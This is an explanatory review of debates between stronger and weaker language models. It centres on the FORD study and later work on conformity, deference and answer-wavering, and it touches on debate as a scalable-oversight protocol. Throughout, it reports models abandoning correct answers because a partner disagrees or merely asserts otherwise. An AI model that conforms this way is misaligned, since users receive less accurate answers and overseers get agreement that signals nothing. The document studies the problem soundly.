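# Debates Between Stronger and Weaker Language Models: Who Gives Way and Whether the Agreed Answer Is Right

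## The question and the debate procedure

In a multi-agent debate, two or more large language models (text-generating systems such as ChatGPT) answer the same question, read each other's reasons and answer again. In *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023) held such debates on commonsense questions, some between models of similar ability and some between a stronger and a weaker one. The models usually reached agreement, and in the unequal debates the stronger model won most disputes. But the answers an unequal pair agreed on were never more accurate than the stronger model's answers alone, and were often less accurate.

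"Stronger" here means only that a model has higher solo accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly by itself. Sometimes the stronger model prevails when it is wrong. The pair then misses a chance to correct an error, but this cannot lower the pair's score below the stronger model's solo accuracy. The score falls below that level only if the weaker model persuades the stronger one to give up right answers more often than it corrects the stronger one's wrong answers.

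### Two designs under one name

People let models debate mainly because discussion seems to improve answers without retraining. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave three copies of a ChatGPT model the same problem, showed each copy the others' solutions and asked for an updated answer, over two rounds. On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, a single copy got 67 percent right, a majority vote among copies that never saw each other's work got 69 percent, and the debating copies got 82 percent. On grade-school math problems, the figures were 77, 81 and 85 percent, with margins of error of about four points, so those results are only weak evidence that debate works better than voting. Du and colleagues also found problems on which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the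 right one.

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, collected 141 studies, and the yearly count rose quickly, from 14 in 2023 to 57 in 2024 and 70 in 2025 by July, when their search ended. They found no agreed definition of the term; some researchers require the debaters to reach consensus and others do not. Of the debate designs, 81.5 percent used copies of a single model and 27.8 percent mixed different models, with some designs counted in both groups. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, also observe that earlier work mostly used copies of one model. Most of the evidence in favour of debate therefore comes from models of equal ability, and it doesn't show what happens when one debater knows more than the other.

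In AI safety research, "debate" often refers instead to a procedure that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. It is meant to help people supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly, a problem now called scalable oversight. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

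Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had changed her mind and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but they are interested in the end of training, when each agent already brings its best argument.

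In the original proposal, the agents choose which answers to defend and may choose the same one. Most experiments have instead fixed the sides in advance. Irving and colleagues did so themselves in a small test with images of handwritten digits, where one program argued for the true digit and another for a false one by revealing single pixels to an automated judge. The judge was right 88.9 percent of the time when the debaters revealed six pixels in total, compared with 59.4 percent when it saw six random pixels. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge had not read. The experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also assigned opposite answers, but included an "open" version in which one debater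 defends the answer it would have picked anyway. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) sets out a new protocol for this design with worst-case guarantees.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish debate from collaborative exchange. In both, two models start with different answers to a question, one right and one wrong. In debate, as they define it, neither model may switch, so the two still disagree at the end and the outcome depends entirely on the judge. In a collaborative exchange, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's at every turn, so the two can end up both right or both wrong. Jiang and colleagues call the second outcome an agreement trap.

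Xiong and colleagues designed a cooperative debate procedure, the Formal Debate framework (FORD). Each model starts with its own answer, gains nothing by winning, and may concede at any turn. An agreement trap is therefore possible in every FORD debate.

### How FORD works

Each model first answers the question alone and adds a short explanation. If all the answers match, the shared answer stands without a debate. Otherwise, the question is disputed and the models debate it.

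The models take turns debating each disputed question. On its turn, a model receives the question and earlier arguments from both sides, then chooses one option and briefly explains why. It may defend its previous answer or switch to another. Debates last at most six rounds for most pairs, four for the pair of ChatGPT versions, and nine when three models take part.

In the concluding step, if the models agree, their answer is final. If they don't, FORD counts the arguments made for each option throughout the debate, and the option with the most wins. This vote is of little use with two models, because it ties when neither changes its stance and both have spoken equally often. A concession settles nearly all two-model debates, so the outcome depends heavily on which model concedes. In the basic version, no model judges who argued better, and a fixed template joins the arguments into a summary.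 Xiong and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge for this step.

In one example debate, the question describes someone who finds an old yearbook while cleaning and has cleaned nothing by the end of the day. Did this person (A) become lost in fond memories, or (B) keep looking through things for more discoveries? ChatGPT chose A because old photos can absorb a person for hours. Davinci-003, another OpenAI model, chose B because looking through things while cleaning would directly explain the lost day. ChatGPT replied that getting lost in memories over a yearbook is a common experience, and that B is less likely. Davinci-003 then wrote that ChatGPT was right and repeated the reason ChatGPT had just given almost word for word, so the agreed answer was A.

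Xiong and colleagues interpret the case as one model supplying a point the other had overlooked, and they count the decision as accurate. They may be right, but the transcript would look much the same if Davinci-003 had simply deferred, because ChatGPT offered no new fact in its reply and only asserted that nostalgia is the more common distraction.

### Measures and baselines

The measure of disagreement is INCON, short for inter-inconsistency. For n questions, let dⱼ be 1 if at least two models give different answers to question j, and 0 if all of them give the same answer. Then

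INCON = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Before the debate, INCON is the share of questions on which the models disagree. Xiong and colleagues recompute it after each round to see how fast the models converge. The yearbook question counts as disputed at the start but not at the end. An INCON of zero means the models agree on every question, though their answers could all be wrong.

A model's dominance is the share of disputed questions on which the other side gives way to it. The yearbook question counts towards ChatGPT's dominance, and would still count if B had been the right answer.

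Two baselines represent collaboration without discussion. Col-S ("soft") uses the answer of one model chosen at random, so its expected score is the average of the models' solo accuracies. Col-H ("hard") counts a question as correct only if every model got it right alone.

For two models and two-option questions, these quantities fit together neatly, provided each model always picks one of the options. Two models that disagree on such a question cannot both be wrong, so exactly one of them is right on every disputed question. If r is the share of disputed questions that the debate settles correctly, then

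accuracy after debate = Col-H + r × INCON

When r is one half, the result is Col-S, the same as tossing a coin to settle each dispute. Xiong and colleagues report a Col-S of 80.61 percent and a Col-H of 71.96 percent for ChatGPT and Davinci-003 on the e-CARE dataset. The difference between the two scores is half of INCON, so the models disagreed on about 17.3 percent of the questions, and a debate that settled every dispute correctly would reach about 89.3 percent. Always siding with ChatGPT, which scored 81.53 percent alone, gives an r of about 0.55. FORD's score for this well-matched pair, 84.74 percent, implies an r of about 0.74.

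The ceiling is 89.3 percent because FORD holds no debate when both models start with the same wrong option, so the error remains. Du and colleagues saw groups go from unanimously wrong to right, but that cannot happen under this procedure.

Col-S also becomes easier to beat as the gap in accuracy between the two models widens. In the example above, ChatGPT alone beats Col-S by less than a point because Davinci-003 is nearly as good. When a strong model is paired with a poor one, their average falls well below the strong model's own score, so a debate can beat Col-S by a wide margin and still do worse than the strong model alone. Debates between unequal models should therefore be compared with the stronger model's solo accuracy.

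### Models, datasets and limits

Four of the six models came from OpenAI: ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), a fixed snapshot of it named ChatGPT-0301, Davinci-003 and GPT-4. The others were LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on LLaMA. Xiong and colleagues combined them in three settings.

| Setting | Models | Most rounds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fair debate (similar ability) | ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | 6 |
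| Fair debate | ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301 | 4 |
| Fair debate | LLaMA and Vicuna | 6 |
| Mismatched debate (very different ability) | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 6 |
| Mismatched debate | LLaMA and ChatGPT | 6 |
| Roundtable debate (three models) | ChatGPT, Davinci-003 and GPT-4 | 9 |
| Roundtable debate | ChatGPT, Davinci-003 and ChatGPT-0301 | 9 |

The questions came from seven multiple-choice datasets. COPA and e-CARE questions require choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, and αNLI questions require choosing the event that best explains what happened in a short story. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, with up to five options per question. Social IQa covers people's motives and reactions, and PIQA covers how to handle physical things, such as where to pour melted butter. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take some unstated steps to answer, such as whether a pear would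 sink in water.

These scores come from 2023 models and are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* stated that Davinci-003 would no longer be available from January 4, 2024, only weeks after the FORD paper appeared, so outside researchers cannot simply rerun the debates that include it. They can still recount the results, because the repository for *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (2023) holds the debate logs and the outputs for each pair and each roundtable.

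Xiong and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. This makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the models sampled their answers. The paper also reports no error bars, so I would hesitate to read much into a difference of a point or less.

 Differences of that size are common in the tables.

The prompts also differed between models. ChatGPT, ChatGPT-0301 and GPT-4 received only the question, while Davinci-003, LLaMA and Vicuna first received a few worked examples with the reasoning spelled out. A gap in solo accuracy between LLaMA and ChatGPT, for example, may therefore be partly due to the prompt.

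The evidence on unequal models is narrower still. The two fair pairs built around ChatGPT debated questions from all seven datasets, but Xiong and colleagues ran the mismatched and roundtable debates only on e-CARE and PIQA. All of FORD's evidence on a stronger model facing a weaker one therefore comes from two pairs of models and two sets of two-option questions.

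## What happened when the models were unequal

### Models of similar ability

Debates between ChatGPT and Davinci-003 are a useful baseline for judging unequal pairs, because the two models performed about equally well alone. *Examining the Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the FORD paper, reports that ChatGPT alone had an average accuracy of 79.21 percent over the seven datasets and Davinci-003 alone had 79.31 percent. After debating, they averaged 81.63 percent.

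The gain varied by dataset. Compared with the better of the two models on each dataset, the pair gained 3.86 points on PIQA and 2.21 on e-CARE, but only 0.14 on StrategyQA. Using the better model for each dataset, without any debate, would have averaged 80.35 percent. Debate added about 1.3 points to that average, two-thirds of it from e-CARE and PIQA. The debates between unequal models used those same two datasets, where debate had helped most.

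In every fair debate, INCON fell after each round. It dropped almost to zero for the two pairs that included ChatGPT, while LLaMA and Vicuna still disagreed on some questions after their last round. ChatGPT and its snapshot ChatGPT-0301 started with different answers on only about 4 percent of e-CARE questions and 6 percent of PIQA questions. Their average rose to 80.05 percent, less than a point above the better of the two.

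LLaMA and Vicuna averaged 71.84 percent accuracy when they debated, compared with 68.58 and 66.87 percent alone. They count as a fair pair because their solo averages are close, but their scores on single datasets were often far apart. On PIQA, LLaMA scored 71.60 percent and Vicuna 60.45 percent, a wider gap than the one between LLaMA and ChatGPT on the same questions. The debate still ended at 72.25 percent, slightly above LLaMA alone, so a gap in accuracy doesn't by itself guarantee that a debate will do worse than its stronger model. On Social IQa, the pair finished about a point below Vicuna, the only case in which a fair pair did worse than its stronger model.

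### The mismatched pairs

Neither mismatched pair improved on its stronger member. The table gives the published scores, in percent.

| Pair | Dataset | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | e-CARE | 81.53 | 85.96 | 85.96 |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | PIQA | 80.74 | 95.21 | 92.71 |
| LLaMA and ChatGPT | e-CARE | 66.97 | 81.53 | 74.88 |
| LLaMA and ChatGPT | PIQA | 70.51 | 80.74 | 75.84 |

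LLaMA's PIQA score here is about a point lower than in the fair-debate results, and Xiong and colleagues do not explain the difference. The preprint also has higher scores for the GPT-4 pair, 86.00 percent on e-CARE and 94.18 percent on PIQA. The e-CARE difference is one question out of 2,122. The PIQA difference is larger and matters below.

GPT-4 usually prevailed over ChatGPT, with a dominance of 92.36 percent on e-CARE and 89.40 percent on PIQA. ChatGPT's dominance over LLaMA was much weaker, at 60.06 percent on e-CARE and 67.92 percent on PIQA. ChatGPT and Davinci-003 were close to even, with ChatGPT's dominance at 53.69 and 53.04 percent on the same datasets.

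A larger lead in accuracy did not mean winning more disputes. On e-CARE, GPT-4 was only 4.4 points more accurate than ChatGPT but won more than nine in ten of their disputes, while ChatGPT was 14.6 points more accurate than LLaMA and won six in ten. Xiong and colleagues say this is because LLaMA was a very bad debater, mostly asserting that its option was more plausible, and ChatGPT tended to waver in response. If that is right, ChatGPT often gave way to a model that had offered it no argument.

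### Which disputes ended with the right answer

The final scores include the questions on which the models agreed from the start, which makes much of the debate's effect hard to see. Xiong and colleagues do not report accuracy on the disputed questions alone, but their scores are enough to calculate it for two-option questions.

Before debating, GPT-4 and ChatGPT were both right on the same 79.00 percent of PIQA questions and disagreed on 17.95 percent (330 of 1,838). GPT-4 was right on 298 of those 330, or 90.3 percent. The final score was 92.71 percent, 13.71 points above the share both had right at the start, so 76.4 percent of the disagreements (13.71 / 17.95) ended with the correct answer. If ChatGPT had always deferred to GPT-4, that share would have been 90.3 percent.

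The same calculation works for the other pairs. The fair pair scored 83.74 percent on e-CARE, not 84.74 percent as stated earlier, so the share of its disputes that ended in the correct answer is 0.68 rather than 0.74.

| Pair (stronger model first) | Dataset | Disputed questions | Disputes on which the stronger model began right | Disputes that ended right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | e-CARE | 17.3% | 55.3% | 68.1% |
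| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | PIQA | 20.5% | 59.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT | e-CARE | 12.8% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT | PIQA | 18.0% | 90.3% | 76.4% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA | e-CARE | 32.8% | 72.2% | 51.9% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA | PIQA | 28.7% | 67.8% | 50.7% |

When ChatGPT and Davinci-003 disagreed, their debates ended in the right answer much more often than if either model's initial answer had always been adopted. The debates favoured the right answer, whichever model held it. ChatGPT and LLaMA did no better than choosing between their initial answers at random. ChatGPT began with the right answer in about seven of ten disputes with LLaMA, so always adopting its answer would have been more accurate than debating.

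On e-CARE, the final score equals GPT-4's own, but the models' agreement was weak evidence that an answer was correct. GPT-4 prevailed in 92.36 percent of the disputes, though it had been right in only 67.3 percent of them. It was therefore wrong in 32.7 percent, while ChatGPT prevailed in at most 7.64 percent. If the dominance figures cover all disputes, at least a quarter of disputes ended with ChatGPT giving up a right answer for GPT-4's wrong one, even if every ChatGPT win corrected an error. An observer who saw only the final answers would have found near-complete agreement and no sign of which agreed answers were wrong.

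### Two separate effects

Dominance mixes the two problems of an unequal debate. The stronger model can prevail when it is wrong, or it can give up a right answer for a wrong one (a harmful flip).

Combining dominance with accuracy separates them. Let x be the number of disputes in which the stronger model gave up a right answer, and y the number in which it gave up a wrong one. Then

x + y = disputes the weaker model won

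x − y = the stronger model's correct answers alone, minus the pair's correct answers after debate

ChatGPT and LLaMA disagreed on 697 e-CARE questions. LLaMA won about 278 of these disputes (39.94 percent), and the pair got 141 fewer questions right than ChatGPT did alone. So ChatGPT gave up a right answer about 210 times and a wrong one about 69 times.

Those counts become more telling when set against the number of chances. ChatGPT began right in 503 of the disputes and wrong in 194.

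| Pair (stronger model first) | Dataset | Stronger model gave way when right | Stronger model gave way when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | e-CARE | 30% of 203 | 66% of 164 |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | PIQA | 24% of 224 | 81% of 153 |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT | e-CARE | 6% of 183 | 12% of 89 |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT (preprint score) | PIQA | 9% of 298 | 25% of 32 |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA | e-CARE | 42% of 503 | 35% of 194 |
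| ChatGPT and LLaMA | PIQA | 36% of 358 | 23% of 170 |

When ChatGPT debated Davinci-003, it was two to three times as likely to give way when it was wrong as when it was right, which is how debate is supposed to work. When it debated LLaMA on the same questions, it was slightly less likely to give way when it was wrong than when it was right. Because the pattern changed with the partner, it is hard to treat willingness to concede as a fixed trait of a model.

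GPT-4 had the opposite problem. On e-CARE, ChatGPT talked it out of a right answer only about ten times. But ChatGPT was right in 89 of their disputes, and GPT-4 accepted the correction in only about ten of those, so its score did not change. The roughly 79 corrections it rejected amount to 3.7 percent of the whole dataset, so accepting them would have improved its score modestly.

These counts assume that every dispute ended with one side giving way and that the dominance figures include all of them. The published figures for GPT-4 on PIQA are inconsistent with that assumption. ChatGPT won 10.6 percent of 330 disputes, or 35. Even if GPT-4 had been right in all 35, conceding them would have lowered its score by at most 1.9 points. The published score fell by 2.5 points, or 46 questions, so concessions cannot account for at least 11 of the lost answers. Xiong and colleagues do not explain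 the gap. The preprint's score gives a loss of 19 questions, which is consistent with 35 concessions if about 27 were harmful and 8 were corrections. Perhaps the dominance figures were carried over from the preprint while the accuracy changed, but only the debate logs could settle that. In both versions, GPT-4 lost accuracy on PIQA by debating a weaker model.

Xiong and colleagues warn in the published abstract that imbalances in ability "can lead to domination by superior LLMs". In the conclusion of the preprint, they add that two weaker models can easily disturb a much stronger one. In FORD's results, the larger losses come from the stronger model giving way. ChatGPT would have scored 6.7 points higher on e-CARE and 4.9 points higher on PIQA had it kept its original answers instead of being swayed by LLaMA.

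### Two weaker models against one

In the roundtable debates, GPT-4 faced ChatGPT and Davinci-003 together. ChatGPT spoke first, Davinci-003 second and GPT-4 last. GPT-4 was still the most influential model, but its dominance was 53.35 percent on e-CARE and 60.25 percent on PIQA, far below its figures against ChatGPT alone. Part of the drop is due to the measure itself, since three models now share the 100 percent and an even split would give each 33 percent.

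The three models debating together were less accurate than GPT-4 alone. They reached 84.78 percent on e-CARE, 1.2 points below GPT-4, and 86.02 percent on PIQA, more than nine points below. The preprint gives 87.21 percent for PIQA, which is eight points below GPT-4. Both scores were above the average of the three models' solo accuracies, 84.28 percent.

A simple vote is a more revealing comparison. With three models and two options, a majority always exists, so the models could have voted on their first answers and skipped the debate. The reported scores don't fix the result of that vote exactly, but on PIQA they confine it to a narrow range:

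- All three models were right on 1,242 questions.
- ChatGPT and exactly one partner were right on another 228.
- Davinci-003 and GPT-4 were right, and ChatGPT wrong, on somewhere between 97 and 153.

A majority was therefore right at the start on 1,567 to 1,623 questions, or 85.3 to 88.3 percent. Both versions of the roundtable score fall inside that range. As far as accuracy goes, up to nine rounds of argument gave about the same result as a show of hands. (On e-CARE the range runs from 79.5 to 87.3 percent, too wide to be of much use.)

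The size of the loss is also what one would expect if two wrong models usually outweighed one right one. GPT-4 was right while both partners were wrong on between 145 and 201 PIQA questions, and the published roundtable score is 169 questions below GPT-4's own. That doesn't prove GPT-4 lost those particular disputes, since some losses and gains may have cancelled out.

Something similar happened to Davinci-003 in the other roundtable, where it faced ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301. One on one, it had won about 46 percent of its disputes with ChatGPT. In the roundtable, its dominance was only 7.24 percent on e-CARE and 4.87 percent on PIQA, because it was outnumbered by two near-identical models that agreed with each other on most questions.

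### Newer models

Not all recent experiments with one strong and two weak models repeat FORD's loss. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested ten groups, each with one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, using seven newer models in total. The questions came from four harder multiple-choice benchmarks, including one on graduate-level science. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. Xu and colleagues measured influence much as FORD measures dominance, by counting how often each side's original answer won when the two sides had disagreed.

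The stronger model prevailed in 79.84 percent of disputes when it spoke first and 58.83 percent when it spoke last. The second figure is close to GPT-4's figures in the roundtable, where GPT-4 also spoke last. Xiong and colleagues had found speaking order unimportant, but they tested it only on evenly matched pairs.

Yet accuracy rose in both speaking orders. The stronger models averaged 62.32 percent alone, while the teams reached 66.43 percent when the stronger model spoke last and 68.78 percent when it spoke first. Two weaker partners can therefore help, probably in part because the stronger models had far more errors to correct than GPT-4 did on PIQA, where it missed fewer than one question in twenty. Another likely reason is that the teams had four rounds to reconsider, while the solo score came from a single answer. Some of the gain might have appeared if the stronger model had debated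 copies of itself. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran such panels for comparison in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* and found no mixed panel that beat its most influential member's best accuracy.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, got results closer to FORD's. They put four models in a team, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on some tasks, and let them talk freely for four rounds before a majority vote. On five difficult benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent lower than their best member, in relative terms. Pappu and colleagues identify this best member, which they call the expert, separately for each question, so a different model may fill the role each time. This is a stricter standard than the solo accuracy of one stronger model, so the gap is not directly comparable with GPT-4's loss. Telling the team which member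 was the expert did not close the gap. The members tended to look for a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

Xu and colleagues changed the models' instructions so that the stronger model would prevail more often, which improved accuracy only up to a point. When they told the stronger model to be less agreeable, it prevailed in 68.38 percent of disputes and the team's accuracy rose from 66.43 to 68.08 percent. When they also told the weaker models to be more agreeable, the stronger model prevailed in 71.43 percent of disputes, but accuracy fell to 67.23 percent. The weaker models apparently deferred in some cases where they could have corrected the answer.

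## Why models give up right answers

In FORD, ChatGPT gave up about 210 right answers on e-CARE to LLaMA, a much less accurate model that hardly argued for its choices. Xiong and colleagues did not test why this happened. Later experiments have examined several possible causes, mostly with other models, so they make some explanations more plausible than others but can't establish why ChatGPT gave way.

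### Pressure from disagreement

Conformity is when a model changes its answer just because others hold a different one, whatever their reasons. Wynn and colleagues looked for it in groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These small models differ greatly in ability, and alone they scored 74.8, 57.0 and 41.6 percent on CommonsenseQA. Each group answered 100 questions per dataset, exchanged answers and reasons for two rounds, and took the majority answer. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds and compared the results with a majority vote on the first answers to isolate the effect of the discussion.

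The table shows accuracy in percent before and after discussion for six of the ten groups. MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
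| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but results on the other datasets were mixed. The losses for two GPT-4o-minis and one Mistral are within the margins of error, so they are weak evidence that one weaker model lowers the accuracy of a stronger majority. Unequal ability can't be the whole cause, since discussion among three copies of Mistral lowered their accuracy on MMLU by 9.2 points. With two Mistrals and one GPT-4o-mini, most of the loss relative to GPT-4o-mini alone came from voting. On MMLU, the vote on first answers was already 16.8 points below GPT-4o-mini's solo accuracy, and discussion lowered the group's accuracy by another 7.0 points.

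Harmful flips outnumbered corrections overall. They were likeliest when no other model shared the right answer, and became rarer as more models agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of social influence. But being outnumbered is also evidence of being wrong. Suppose three models answer a two-option question independently, one with accuracy p and the other two with accuracy q. If the first model finds itself alone, then

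odds that it is right = p / (1 − p) × ((1 − q) / q)²

If all three models are right 75 percent of the time, the odds that the lone model is right are 1 to 3, and it should switch. If the lone model is right 90 percent of the time and its partners 60 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favor, and it should keep its answer. A strong model that doesn't know its partners are weak could therefore give up right answers even when it weighs the votes sensibly. We can't tell from the flip counts whether a model switched for this reason or just because it tends to agree.

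Wynn and colleagues also tried to discourage agreement by promising the model a fixed payoff for each correct answer and telling it to maximise its total. They borrowed the idea from surveys in which cash rewards reduced partisan bias in answers to factual questions. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they rose. The models received no payment, and an incentive does little to help a model that can't tell which answer is right.

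### Trouble judging arguments

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of models logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The teams had to work out the roles from the characters' statements, debating one character at a time. Debate improved accuracy overall, raising it from 6.0 to 46.7 percent on six-character puzzles.

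The models differed widely in how often they corrected themselves after starting a round in a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer in 34.4 percent of these cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weakest models, in 3.6 percent. Models that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time.

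Those low figures reflect models' failure to drop wrong answers, not a tendency to give up right ones. Wu and colleagues found that models in the minority kept right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. This part of the study therefore does more to explain why GPT-4 rejected corrections in FORD than why ChatGPT switched from right answers to wrong ones.

To test whether models followed good arguments, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument. Models that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90 percent of the time, while those that did not were generally right less than 55 percent of the time. On eight-character puzzles, however, when GPT-5 mini gave a highly rated argument, its teammates ended up right 80 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the teammates of GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model. Wu and colleagues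 call this a paradox and suggest that weak models cannot recognise good reasoning. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 mini's teammates were both weaker models, whereas GPT-4.1 mini's included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was strong enough to find many of the answers itself.

A more direct test keeps the wrong answer fixed and changes only the text that comes with it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) assigned a model the right answer to a question, showed it one partner's wrong answer, and recorded how often it adopted that answer.

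| What the partner gave | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasons | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce. Comparing the rows is more useful, although length alone may explain some of the longer texts' effect. Plausible wrong reasons misled all three models most often. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to switch and DeepSeek less likely, so the models differ in how well they detect an empty argument. A bare answer was enough to make GPT-4o switch in nearly two-thirds of these cases, which makes ChatGPT's concessions to LLaMA's bare assertions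 less surprising.

### Deference to a more capable partner

If models recognise and defer to greater ability, the weaker model in a pair should give way more often than the stronger one. Barkett's master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), tested this by having pairs of models rate how positive film reviews were on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model gave a rating, saw its partner's, and could then revise its own. Barkett varied what the prompt said about each model's rank, with about 500 trials per condition, and counted any move of more than 0.01 towards the partner's rating as deference.

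| Ranks given in the prompt | GPT-4.1 nano (stronger) deferred | GPT-3.5 Turbo (weaker) deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Weaker model senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Equal rank | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| No ranks | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The weaker model deferred in 74 to 78 percent of trials, whatever its rank. Barkett concludes that capability matters more than status and suggests that the models have some implicit sense of which is more capable.

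The stronger model's results don't fit that conclusion well. It deferred about as often as the weaker one unless the prompt made it the senior partner. Each model also saw only a number from the other, which reveals very little about ability. Two equally ranked copies of GPT-4.1 nano deferred less, at 42.5 and 44.1 percent, but copies probably gave identical ratings more often, which would leave neither a different rating to move towards.

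The clearer finding is that calling the stronger model senior in the prompt halved its deference. Barkett did not measure whether the revised ratings were more accurate, so the thesis doesn't show whether deferring less would help in a debate. FORD assigned no ranks. Its prompts for LLaMA labelled the two sides only "You" and "Me", so LLaMA had no name or title to defer to when it debated ChatGPT.

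### Changes of mind without a partner

All these experiments count changes of answer after contact with a partner, but some of those changes would have happened anyway. Hao and colleagues measured how many by asking five copies of GPT-4o the same 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of them, even though they ran at temperature 0, the setting FORD used to make its results repeatable.

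Hao and colleagues then had each copy answer the disputed questions again in three ways, always starting from its original answer. Copies changed their answers 37.0 percent of the time when they reconsidered alone, 46.9 percent when they saw the other copies' answers, and 50.6 percent when they also saw the other copies' reasons. In 55.1 percent of the 2,436 changes made after seeing only the others' answers, the copy had also changed its answer when reconsidering alone, though not always to the same answer.

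For a strict test of conformity, Hao and colleagues considered only the 3,277 cases in which a copy had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29.3 percent, or 18 percent of all the cases they studied), the copy adopted another copy's answer after seeing the others'. Even among these changes, more corrected an error (349) than replaced a right answer with a wrong one (295). The other 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

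Discussion also made the group's final answers no more accurate than having each copy reconsider alone. The majority vote was right on 77.35 percent of all questions either way, but the copies used 57 percent more tokens (the units of text that models process) when they read each other's reasons.

These results come from a single round of exchange between equally able models. Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent, so GPT-4o's rate can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's in FORD.

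FORD had no condition in which a model reconsidered alone, and its mismatched debates used two-option questions, so any change of answer moved a model to its partner's answer and counted as a concession. If ChatGPT had changed its answer in 40 percent of its e-CARE disputes with LLaMA, regardless of which model was right, it would have given up about 201 right answers and 78 wrong ones. FORD's scores imply that it actually gave up about 210 and 69. Wavering could therefore explain most of the lost right answers, even if LLaMA persuaded ChatGPT of nothing. Wavering can't explain the debates with Davinci-003, in which ChatGPT gave way far more often when it was wrong.

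### FORD's prompt and speaking order

FORD's debate prompt may also have encouraged models to waver. At each turn, it includes a warning that the opponent's opinion "is not always true", but it follows the opponent's latest argument with the question "Do you think I am more reasonable?" This question is leading, since a model that agrees has conceded. Xiong and colleagues tried to limit wavering by leaving each side's chosen option out of the prompt, but they did not test a neutral question.

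The wording of a prompt can make a model much more likely to change its answer. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions when asked to answer again, and 16.7 percent when asked to reconsider. A leading question might have a similar effect, but it can't explain why ChatGPT treated LLaMA and Davinci-003 so differently, because the prompt it received was the same in both cases.

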